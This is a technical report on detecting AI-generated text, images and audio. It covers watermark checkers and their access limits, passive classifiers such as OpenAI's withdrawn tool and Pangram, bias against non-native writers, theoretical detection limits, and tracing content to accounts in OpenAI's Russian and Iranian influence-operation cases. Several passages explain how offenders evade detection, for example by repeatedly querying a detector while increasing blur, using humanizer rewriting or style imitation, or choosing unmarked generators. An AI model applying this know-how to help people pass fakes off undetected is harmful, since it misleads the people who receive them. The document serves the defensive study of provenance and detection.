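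Google can improve the decoder at any time, but it cannot change the marks in pictures that people have already shared. Any weakness in an old encoder therefore remains in those marks, and the detector has to keep recognising them.

### Who should be able to check

A public detector helps people who receive fakes, but it also helps the people who make them, because they can edit a marked picture, upload it, and repeat until the detector finds no mark. Providers have mainly tried to limit this by restricting the number of checks, the detail in the results, or who can use the detector.

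Google's site sets daily limits and bans automated bulk checking. In the Gemini app, the limit is about ten images, ten videos and ten audio files in 24 hours. These limits hinder attacks that work out an invisible change from thousands of answers, but ten checks are enough for a cruder attack. Suppose an offender prepares 1,000 versions of a fake, each slightly more blurred than the last. If blurring steadily weakens the mark, checking the middle version shows which half to search next, and ten checks will find the least blurred version in which the detector misses the mark. The same amount of blur may then work on similar pictures. The mark's robustness protects it in this case, because that version may look too bad to use.

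A yes-or-no answer hides the score that an offender could use to guide edits, but it also prevents honest users from telling a borderline result from an overwhelming one. An early version of Google's tool showed customers three levels of confidence.

Limiting a detector to vetted users, as Anthropic does with Claude's text mark, keeps most offenders away from it. In May 2026 Google announced a detection service that other companies' software could query, but opened it first to trusted partners, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings AI Content Verification To Search*. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* reports that Google had held back a public version partly to avoid showing bad actors how to get around the mark. Vetted access suits platforms and newsrooms, which need to check many files, but it doesn't help a voter or a parent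 who has been sent one suspicious video. California requires large providers to offer the public a free detector for images, video and audio.

Google lets everyone run a few checks and approved partners run bulk checks, which seems a sensible compromise. An offender patient enough to edit and re-check a picture until the detector finds no mark could often use a generator that adds no mark instead, so the public site helps offenders less than it first appears to. It would help them more if nearly all good generators marked their output.

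### Private and delegated detection

Uploading a file also has a drawback for honest users, because it gives the provider a copy. Rijo reports that Google deletes uploads after returning a result but keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours. A law firm may be unwilling to upload a confidential document, and it cannot check that the provider's answer is correct.

Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, solve both problems for text with a version of the green-list scheme. The key determines whether each token is green, given the few tokens before it. The person checking, whom they call the auditor, needs to learn these colours without showing the provider the text. For each combination *x* of a token and its context, the steps are:

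1. The auditor converts *x* into an element H(*x*) of a mathematical group and raises it to a secret random power *r*. The result, H(*x*)^*r*, looks random to the provider.
2. The provider raises this to the power of its secret key *k* and returns H(*x*)^(*rk*), with a proof that it used the key it had committed to in advance.
3. The auditor checks the proof and removes *r*, which leaves H(*x*)^*k*. A further hash turns this into a number that determines the colour.

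The auditor then counts the green tokens and runs the binomial test. The provider learns how many combinations the auditor sent, but not what they were. The provider can refuse to answer, but a false answer would fail the check. The auditor can also give the text and the record of the exchange to a third party, such as a judge, who can verify the result without the key.

Luan and colleagues used a threshold meant to allow ten false alarms per million texts. They got six false alarms in a million unmarked texts and detected 99.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens, but paraphrasing weakened the mark substantially.

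However, VOW makes the offender's problem easier. The auditor learns the colour of every token, not just a yes or no, and an offender could use the colours to decide which words to change. Luan and colleagues showed that someone with this kind of feedback can also assemble text that tests positive. The provider can't see the text, so it can't notice someone repeatedly submitting the same article with small changes. VOW is therefore better suited to its intended use, an organisation checking documents it already holds, than to a website open to everyone. It also doesn't carry over directly to SynthID's image mark, whose decoder is a large neural network instead of a simple function applied to short pieces of text.

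*Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different worry, that someone with a detection key may use it where they shouldn't. For example, an employer could test private drafts, or a stranger could scan a person's posts to learn which subjects they ask a chatbot about. In this design, a classifier labels each output, for example by subject, and the mark depends on the label. The provider can then issue keys that work only for certain labels. A conference could give each subject-area chair a key for papers in that area, and marked papers in other areas would look unmarked to that chair.

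A key holder can still edit a text within their area until the mark disappears, or share the key. The design also relies on the classifier giving the same label after small edits, since a changed label would make the key useless. A negative result becomes even harder to interpret, because the text may be unmarked or outside the key's scope.

| Way of checking | What the person checking learns | What the provider learns |
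|---|---|---|
| Public site | Whether a file carries a mark and, for video and audio, where | The file and the account that uploaded it |
| Service for vetted partners | Results for many files | The files and which partner sent them |
| VOW, for text | The colour of each token and a result that others can verify | The number of combinations, but not the text |
| Key limited by label | Whether texts within its scope carry a mark | Nothing about individual checks, which the key holder runs alone |

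### Why a negative answer proves little

Better access does not help with a picture that was never marked. The public site covers four companies. It does not list ElevenLabs, which makes voice-generation tools, although Google named it in May as one of the companies adopting SynthID. Meta has its own mark and checker. Constantin reports that Reuters found in July that the checker missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Open-weight models are a larger gap, because SynthID's encoder is a separate step that their users can skip.

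Suppose a journalist thinks a picture is equally likely to be real or generated, and half of all generated pictures come from tools the detector covers. If the detector finds 98% of the marks, a negative result lowers the chance that the picture is generated from 50% to 34%. A perfect detector would lower it to 33%. If only one generated picture in ten comes from a covered tool, the chance is still 47% after a negative result. Coverage therefore matters far more than improvements in accuracy, and it is likely to be lowest for damaging fakes, because their makers can choose a generator that doesn't mark its output.

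### Marks and metadata together

Signed metadata can provide some information that a mark does not. A generated logo may be too plain to mark, but its Content Credentials can still record which tool made it and when. Google's Pixel phones also sign a record when they take a picture, so that people can check that the photograph is authentic. A signed record can list several edits made with different companies' tools, whereas a mark may show only that one of those tools was involved.

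The mark becomes more useful as people share the file. A re-saved copy or a screenshot may lose the record but keeps the changed pixels, so the detector can usually still find the mark. Google advises cropping a screenshot closely around the picture before checking it, since menus and neighbouring images make detection less accurate.

A mark can also help recover a lost record. The C2PA standard allows a provider to keep a copy of the record online and put an identifier for it in the mark. A checker that reads the identifier from a screenshot could then fetch the record. The Gemini app cannot yet do this, because it reads only records stored in the file.

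People still have to choose the right checker. SynthID Detector looks only for the mark, while the Gemini app and OpenAI's page also look for Content Credentials but recognise fewer companies' marks. Someone with an original file should therefore check its Content Credentials as well. SynthID Detector is the better place to start for a screenshot of unknown origin.

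## Recognising output that carries no mark: OpenAI's withdrawn classifier and later detectors

If output was never marked, a provider can fall back on passive detection. OpenAI tried this for text while its watermark was still a prototype. On 31 January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, it released a free online classifier that judged whether a text was likely to be AI-written. It withdrew the tool on 20 July, citing a "low rate of accuracy". Two of the classifier's four authors, Kirchner and Aaronson, had also worked on the watermark.

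### OpenAI's classifier and the base-rate problem

OpenAI's launch announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), reported that, on a set of challenging English texts, the classifier labelled 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones "likely AI-written".

Suppose a teacher runs the classifier on 1,000 essays, of which 100 are generated. It flags 26 of those 100 and 81 of the 900 human-written ones, so only 24% of the 107 flagged essays are generated. The absence of a flag lowers the chance that an essay is generated only from 10% to 8%. If half the essays were generated, 74% of the flags would be right. The reliability of a flag therefore depends on how common generated text is among the texts being checked, which a provider rarely knows.

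OpenAI made the classifier by fine-tuning a language model on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and one by a model from OpenAI or another organisation. It did much worse on unfamiliar material. Detectors are usually judged by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen generated text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The Decoder reported an AUROC of 0.97 on OpenAI's ordinary validation texts and 0.66 on challenging ones.

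OpenAI warned that such classifiers can be extremely confident and wrong about text unlike their training data. It called its own classifier very unreliable below 1,000 characters and advised against using it on code or on text in languages other than English. No classifier can determine whether a person or a model wrote out the first 1,000 prime numbers, because the correct list is always the same, and watermarks fail on such text for the same reason.

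### Word probabilities and trained classifiers

One way to detect generated text needs no training examples. A reference language model reads the text and computes how predictable each token was:

surprise = −(1/*N*) Σ log P(*d*ᵢ | *d*₁, …, *d*ᵢ₋₁),

where *d*ᵢ is the token at position *i* and *N* is the number of tokens. A token to which the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a 1% chance adds 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. Language models tend to write predictable text, so a low score suggests a machine.

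But some human writing is predictable too. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) used a small Llama model to score Czech texts, with lower scores for more predictable text. Generated texts averaged 2.14, and the human newspapers, magazines and books they imitated averaged 3.30. Thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT averaged only 2.34, so a threshold halfway between 2.14 and 3.30 would wrongly flag most of them.

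Later methods are meant to correct for this. DetectGPT makes many small changes to a text and checks whether they lower its probability, which they usually do if the model wrote it. Binoculars compares the text's predictability under two related models. These methods tend to work best when they use the model that wrote the text, and a provider has that model for its own output. But the provider still lacks the user's prompt, and words that look surprising without it may have been obvious given the prompt.

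Trained classifiers such as OpenAI's learn the differences between human and generated text from examples. Pangram, a commercial detector, is a neural network of this type. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram's developers pair human texts with closely matching generated ones, which makes it harder for the classifier to rely on topic. They also look for examples it gets wrong and train it further on those. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (2026) identifies the main weakness of trained classifiers as learning the quirks of particular models and doing badly on text from others.

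### What independent tests found

Detector companies advertise near-perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collects their claims, including 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for Pangram and 99.39% for GPTZero. Independent tests largely support the claim that these two products seldom flag human writing as AI-generated, but how much generated text they catch depends on how it was produced.

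*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, August 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages from four language models. The passages ranged from product reviews averaging 80 words to novel excerpts averaging nearly 1,000. Jabarian and Imas then ran the generated passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detection. GPTZero missed about half or more of the rewritten passages in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Both made more mistakes on very short texts, and Pangram no longer gives a verdict on texts under 50 words.

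Epoch AI, a research group, tried a simpler way of evading detection in June 2026. It showed three recent models five passages by a published author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations and GPTZero 11%, although both detectors caught nearly everything the models wrote from a plain prompt. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations.

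*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports the largest recent test. In it, 23 model versions each reduced thousands of old journal abstracts to key points and wrote new abstracts from those points. The detector Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, even though a verdict of "AI-assisted" counted as a correct detection.

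| Test | Detector | Texts | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | English, six genres | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7%, depending on the model |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | English, six genres | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9%, depending on the model |
| Epoch AI, plain prompts | Pangram | English, about 500 words | 0% | 0% |
| Epoch AI, imitated style | Pangram | English, about 500 words | 0% | 10% |
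| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram | English abstracts, rewritten by a model | 0.02% | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |
| Al Ali and colleagues | Plagramme | Czech, up to 512 words | 0% to 6%, depending on the source | 1% to 35%, depending on the source |

The false-alarm rates of zero are less precise than they look. A detector with a true rate of one in 500 would quite often produce no false alarms on Epoch AI's 495 human passages. The rate from 5,000 abstracts is more precise, and it is well below the one in 1,000 that Zhao and colleagues gave in 2024 as the usual minimum for passive detectors. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* quotes still lower error rates that Pangram has published for a newer version, but none of these tests used that version.

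Because false alarms are so rare, a flag is much stronger evidence than it was in 2023. If one abstract in ten is a Muse-Glimmer rewrite, about 99% of Pangram's flags are correct. But when Pangram doesn't flag an abstract, the chance that it is a rewrite only falls from 10% to 8%, the same drop as with OpenAI's classifier.

Institutions already act on such flags. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened its position papers with Pangram and rejected 178 of them without review, 18.4% of the submissions to that track. If the false positive rate for old abstracts also holds for position papers, nearly all of those flags were correct. But papers written with a model that Pangram recognises poorly would have passed the screening.

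### Why a new model can defeat an old detector

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors, setting each to flag 1% of human abstracts. For 18 of 20 new versions, a detector trained only on the company's earlier models caught more than 85% of the rewrites. The exceptions were GPT-5 (26.6%) and Muse-Glimmer (3.8%), the two models whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest models also failed on an older one, catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

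Keeping old detectors in service alongside new ones increases false positives. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors and counted a flag from any one of them as a detection, they caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. One detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

A provider is better placed than a journal to detect a new model's output, because it has the model before anyone else and can train a detector before release. Detectors trained on the model version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites, but they had the advantage of training on abstracts from the same journal.

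A passive detector also doesn't identify whose model wrote the text. The detector trained on a version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model. If OpenAI used this detector to look for misuse of its own service, it would investigate texts that its models never wrote.

### Non-native writers

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues raised the best-known objection to text detectors, which is that they often mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for a model's. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2025) describes how they ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one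 detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had especially low perplexity, meaning that a language model found their wording predictable, probably because people with a limited vocabulary choose common words.

Newer tests reproduce this gap for some detectors but not for others. When Al Ali and colleagues ran the commercial detector Plagramme on the same English essays, it flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores had almost no relation to perplexity, so some other trait must explain the remaining gap. They found no systematic bias in Czech. Learners' essays were less predictable than those of native schoolchildren, apparently because grammatical mistakes lowered predictability more than limited vocabulary raised it.

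The most reassuring evidence comes from real application essays of 250 to 500 words. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used GPTZero to check 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged virtually none from the three years before ChatGPT, and they found no evidence of more false alarms for international applicants or people who had taken an English test. However, applicants to a selective graduate programme probably write better English than most learners.

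Length may explain part of the disagreement. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, found that its own detector's results differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

Free detectors are a bigger worry. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT existed. False positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a method based on word probabilities. Editing by a native speaker raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered MAGE's from 17% to 8%. The author and the content stayed the same, so these detectors were responding to style. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it can't measure bias against non-native writers,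 and one of its authors works for the editing company.

### Testing a picture with the generator

For pictures, a provider can do more than train a classifier on its own output. It can also test how easily its generator reproduces the suspicious picture. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?*, do this in three steps:

1. They hide part of the picture.
2. They ask the model to restore the missing part.
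3. They measure how closely the result matches the original.

A close match suggests that the model made the picture, because the hidden part is something the model would tend to draw. Some services don't accept pictures with a part missing, so for those Bai and colleagues train a cheaper substitute to imitate the model they want to test.

On datasets from eight diffusion model variants, the method beat earlier ones by 4.31% in mean average precision, a measure of how well a detector ranks generated pictures above real ones. A provider would still have to measure how often the method wrongly flags a real photograph as generated, especially one whose missing part is easy to guess, such as clear sky.

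The evidence is no-box because the prompt behind the suspicious picture is unknown, but the test needs black-box access because it sends new queries to the model. A provider can run the test on its own model if it keeps old versions running, but a newsroom would have to query every candidate service.

*SPRINT* (Secret Pixel Reconstruction fingerprINTing; Yao and Juarez, 2025) identifies which generator made an image without new queries to the generators at the time of the check. Beforehand, the verifier collects sample images from each candidate generator and uses a secret key to choose a small set of pixel positions. The verifier then trains a separate network for each generator, called a reconstructor, to predict the values at those positions from the full image. Each reconstructor learns the regularities of one generator, so its errors are small on that generator's images and larger on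 others. To check a suspicious image, the verifier runs every reconstructor on it and names the generator whose reconstructor makes the smallest error.

A key protects the check, much as it does with a watermark, but the verifier adds nothing to the image. An attacker who knows the method but not the key can build a copy of the detector, but it will be trained on the wrong pixels. In tests on generated faces, SPRINT identified the correct generator 99.17% of the time among 12 generators of different kinds, and 98.83% among six closely related versions of StyleGAN2. Attempts to hide an image's source or imitate another generator succeeded about 1% of the time or less.

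These attackers could not query the detector and adjust a picture in response, which a public checking site might let them do. The method's robustness also falls sharply if a large share of the secret positions leaks. Every picture in the tests above came from one of the known generators. A provider can't assume this of a suspicious picture, which may be a photograph or come from a generator the provider has never seen.

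In a second test, Yao and Juarez trained the detector on a single version of a generator and tested whether it rejected nearby versions it had not seen. The average AUROC was 99.30%. The detector can therefore distinguish a generator from slightly changed versions, which would help an auditor check that a company still serves the model it had certified. The test doesn't show how often the detector would misclassify real photographs as that generator's work.

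### A limit on all detectors, and the reply

If generated content becomes similar enough to human content, no passive detector can work well. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, put a number on this using the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text:

TV = max |P_machine(*E*) − P_human(*E*)|,

where *E* can be any set of texts. If 30% of generated texts and 10% of human ones contain a certain phrase, and no other set of texts shows a larger difference, TV is 0.2. It is 0 when the two sources are identical and 1 when they never produce the same text.

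At any threshold, the texts that a detector flags form one such set. Its true positive rate can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV, and it can't exceed 1. Averaging this limit over all false positive rates gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC is at most 0.68. A detector that flags 1% of human texts could then catch at most 21% of generated ones. Catching 90% at that false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

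The theorem doesn't determine how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve, and offer two small experiments in support. One used artificial data, and the other compared four sizes of GPT-2 after sorting the vocabulary into five groups, because the distance between real text distributions is too hard to estimate directly. In both, larger models came closer to the text they imitated.

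Later results suggest that real chatbots have not come that close. Any detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate gives a minimum for TV. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in their study, and it caught 97.4% of that model's rewrites at a 1% false positive rate, so TV for those abstracts was about 0.96 or more. Pangram missed most of that model's rewrites, even though they could be distinguished from human writing. The bound probably matters more when a user tells a model to imitate a particular writer, as in Epoch AI's test.

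Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a verifier often has more than one text. With *n* independent texts from the same source, the distance between the two possibilities grows towards 1:

TVₙ ≈ 1 − exp(−*n*·*I*),

where *I*, the Chernoff information, measures how much evidence one text provides. Unless human and machine text are exactly alike, enough texts will tell them apart.

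If a trait appears in 60% of generated posts and 40% of human ones, flagging single posts that have it would be unworkable, because it would wrongly accuse 40% of human writers. A platform with 100 posts from each account could instead flag accounts where more than 50 posts show the trait. It would then flag about 2% of human accounts and miss about 3% of automated ones. The number of posts needed grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two rates, so if the difference were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the platform would need about 400 posts per account.

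The calculation treats an account's posts as independent draws from human writing in general, but they all come from one person. If that person's normal style has the trait, most of their posts will have it, and collecting more posts will make a false accusation look more certain. This could happen to a non-native writer whose vocabulary resembles a model's. Accounts that mix human and generated posts are also harder to classify.

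A provider has many samples when a platform hands over the history of a suspected bot account or when one website publishes hundreds of articles, but only one when a teacher sends in an essay or a fraud victim forwards a message. Even with a large collection, somebody has to know which texts share a source. The platform knows which account posted each text, but the provider usually sees only the text.

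## Tracing content to an account: stored outputs, user-specific marks and the ChatGPT influence campaigns

To stop an offender, a provider has to trace a piece of content to the account that requested it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose accounts the company identified and banned. Much of the evidence came from what the operators typed into ChatGPT, so it is unclear how far OpenAI could have got with the published content alone.

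### What the operators made and where it appeared

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names, mostly on the conflict between the US and Iran, to small and medium-sized news sites. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the emails to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 of the articles in about a dozen outlets. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes a column in a small Florida newspaper in which one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", warned Americans about the consequences of the war. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles under four of the invented names, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), which cites NBC News.

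The same operators generated batches of social media comments in Persian and English. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports more than two dozen series of hostile replies to posts by Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster in Britain. The comments usually got a few likes, many from the operation's own accounts.

The Russian operators wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics there, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. They appear to have used a fake persona called Mia Clark to control the Social Research Center, a supposed research platform on India's relations with the region. The center published more than 60 articles, according to Lautman (2026) in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. Local researchers seem to have written much of this material themselves, apparently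 without knowing whom they were working for.

The Russians also made fakes. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an audio clip in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another clip, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government had to deny. The operators also said they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. According to NPR, a Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a Polish article about it drew a response from a far-right member of the European Parliament.

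OpenAI rates the reach of such campaigns on a scale from 1 to 6. It gave the Iranian comments a 2, the Iranian articles a 4 and the Russian campaign a 5, the highest rating in any of its reports so far. These ratings measure how far a story travelled, not whether it changed anyone's mind. The operators took credit for events they had no part in, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".

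### What exposed them

Johnson, Antoniuk and NPR describe the evidence behind OpenAI's conclusions, and most of that evidence was never public. They do not explain what first drew OpenAI's attention to the accounts.

The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. Some of these reports discussed wage scales, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center, so OpenAI concluded that the group probably ran the centre rather than just watched it. The operators wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Russian and hid their location with VPNs. They also asked repeatedly about Politology, an organisation that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence network. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped get them caught.

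OpenAI used published material mostly to check what it had learned from the accounts. For example, when the operators boasted about the Lima events, OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press.

Other investigators had found related evidence. The name of one invented journalist, "Michael Harrison", had already appeared in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Lautman describes a separate investigation, published in July, that found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions linked to Politology, though it did not connect them to the accounts in OpenAI's report.

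In an earlier case, the investigation did start from content. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that AI-generated social media posts had led it to a much broader operation, which included a website of copied and misattributed academic work and a "sovereignty" index that favored Russia. The operation seems to have reached few people. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a case closer to the Russian one. Operators asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection.

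The table gives a rough judgement of what OpenAI could have traced in the October cases if it had started from the content and searched its records.

| Content | ChatGPT's part in it | Could the content have led to an account? |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian articles | Polishing of long texts | Probably, if the published wording stayed close to the output |
| Iranian comments | Whole comments, in batches | Sometimes, but a short comment may resemble many unrelated outputs |
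| Russian audio clips | Scripts for some recordings | Perhaps, by searching for a transcript of the clip |
| The research centre's articles | Apparently little | Mostly not |
| Emails to schools in Lima | Unclear | Only if a school had forwarded one |

The Iranian articles are the best example in favor of working from content, because one Hoskins column could have led to an account, and the account to the other six names. But someone would first have had to suspect the column, and the editors who published it evidently did not. A watermark would not have helped with the earlier articles either, because OpenAI did not mark ChatGPT's text until October 2026. A passive detector might have flagged some of them as AI-assisted, but a lot of honest journalism is AI-assisted too.

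In the Russian campaign, the published content would have exposed a few fakes at most. The evidence that Russians controlled the research centre was in staffing reports they never meant to publish, and a provider that keeps no logs would not have had those reports.

### Searching stored outputs by meaning

To search text by meaning, a provider stores each answer with the account, the time and an embedding. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a suspicious article arrives, the provider computes its embedding *v* and looks for the stored embedding *u* with the highest cosine similarity,

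*s* = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

The cosine similarity of the two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. If the best match scores above a threshold, the provider opens the record. A match can survive the paraphrasing that removes most text watermarks, because the meaning stays largely the same.

Krishna, Song and colleagues tested the idea in 2023, in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They built a database of 15 million outputs from one language model, had another model paraphrase texts from it, and searched the database for matches. The search recognised 80% to 97% of the paraphrased texts, depending on the setting, while wrongly matching 1% of human-written ones. The same paraphrasing model cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6% at the same false positive rate.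 When Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased texts several times in a row, retrieval caught far fewer of them.

A database of fifteen million answers is small by now, since a popular chatbot writes more than that in a day. The search returns the best match among all the records, so each added record makes it more likely that an unrelated text will come close. Embeddings make this worse for news because they compare texts by meaning. If 5,000 people ask a chatbot to summarise the same speech, their summaries will mean nearly the same thing, and the best match for a propaganda article about the speech could come from any of their accounts.

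A provider should therefore use the embedding only to find candidates and then compare the wording. Thirty identical words in a row are much better evidence than a similar argument, unless both texts quote the same source. Comparing the wording would suit a case like the Iranian one, where the operators had ChatGPT polish articles and had little reason to rewrite them afterwards.

The date of the record also matters. Suppose a fact-checker pastes a published Hoskins column into ChatGPT and asks for a corrected copy. The output will match the column almost word for word, and a search that ignores dates would lead investigators to the fact-checker. Only a record from before the column was first published can help identify its source, and even that record may belong to an honest editor who ran a submitted draft through the chatbot.

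### Searching images by fingerprint

The provider can store a short fingerprint of each image. In a simple version, software shrinks the image, compares the brightness of neighbouring areas and records the results as 64 bits. Re-saving an image usually changes only a few of these bits, so the provider counts a stored fingerprint as a match if it differs from the suspicious image's fingerprint in, say, eight bits or fewer.

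If the fingerprints of unrelated pictures behaved like coin flips, two of them would come that close with probability

(1/2⁶⁴) Σ C(64, *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to 8,

which is about 2.8 in 10 billion. C(64, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* bits differ. In a database of a billion pictures, an unrelated picture would then have a 24% chance of at least one false match. With one such fingerprint for each of the 180 billion images and videos that Google has marked, an unrelated picture would match about 50 of them.

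Accepting at most four differing bits would reduce false matches to about one per 150 unrelated pictures, but the search would miss more edited copies. A longer fingerprint is the better remedy. The fingerprint bits of real pictures also aren't random, so two photographs of a sunset over the sea may agree in most of them. As with text, someone has to look at both pictures before acting on a match.

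Zhao and colleagues count storage among the drawbacks of this method, but fingerprints take little space. A 64-bit fingerprint and an account number of the same length take 16 bytes together, so 180 billion such records take just under three terabytes and fit on a single hard disk. Text is also manageable, since a billion answers of 2,000 characters take about two terabytes before compression. Keeping every full-size picture and video for later comparison would need far more storage. Deciding whether a company should keep such a record at all is harder than finding room for it.

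### Marks that identify an account

A user-specific mark lets the provider trace content to an account without storing the content. The provider can, for example, encode an account number in a multi-bit mark. Distinguishing a hundred million accounts takes at least 27 bits, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million, and correcting reading errors takes more. Practical text marks usually carry fewer bits than that.

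The other way, which suits text better, is to give every account its own key and test the text against each key in turn. For a 400-token text, a 30-layer SynthID-Text mark and 100 million accounts, this takes about a trillion small calculations. A company can do that for one text under investigation, but not for every post on a social network. Anthropic says that nothing in Claude's text mark identifies a user.

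Each key is one more chance of a false match. If a single test wrongly matches an unrelated text with probability α, and the provider tests *N* keys independently, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − α)ᴺ,

or roughly *N*α while that product is small. The table shows what this means for a test that looks very strict and for one that is 100,000 times stricter.

| Accounts tested | One false match per million tests | One false match per 100 billion tests |
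|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 million | Practically certain, with about 100 accounts matching | 1 in 1,000 |

Identifying the account that generated a text takes more text than detecting the provider's shared mark. To detect the shared mark with one false alarm in 1,000, a provider needs a score about 3.1 standard deviations above chance. To find one account among 100 million with the same overall risk, it needs a score of about 6.7. The score grows with the square root of the number of free word choices, so identifying the account requires about 4.7 times as many choices. With one layer of SynthID-Text's tournament and evenly balanced choices, that means about 720 choices instead of about 150. Many texts long enough to show that Gemini or Claude wrote them would be too short to identify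 the account.

An investigator can avoid much of this by narrowing the list of accounts first. If a platform reports that one of 20 customers probably wrote a post, the provider tests 20 keys, and even the looser test in the table has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of a false match. The investigator has to fix the list before running any tests, because choosing the 20 best-scoring accounts afterwards brings back the same risk of false matches. Pooling several articles under one byline also gives much more evidence than testing one, provided they all came from the same account.

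Images have room for far more bits. Suppose a provider uses the 40-bit mark from the earlier example to give 100 million accounts random numbers. If it accepts a match on at least 35 bits, an unmarked picture will match about 69 accounts. If it requires at least 39, about one unmarked picture in 270 will still match an account. But SynthID-O carries 136 bits. If a provider used them all for account numbers and accepted up to 20 wrong bits, fewer than one unmarked picture in a billion would match any of the 100 million accounts. The strongest combined edits caused about 14 wrong bits, so many heavily edited pictures would still be traceable.

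These figures depend on the binomial test's assumptions, so a provider would have to check the false-positive rate on real unmarked pictures before closing an account. If the figures hold, identifying users is realistic for images but doubtful for short texts.

### Naming the wrong person

Even a low error rate can produce a steady number of false accusations. Suppose outsiders send a provider 10,000 suspicious texts in a year, 500 of which came from its own accounts. The provider tests each text against all its users' keys, with an overall false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and correctly traces 60% of its own texts. It will name 300 accounts correctly and about ten wrongly. At the 1% false positive rate of the 2023 retrieval experiment, about 95 of the 9,500 other texts would match an innocent customer's record.

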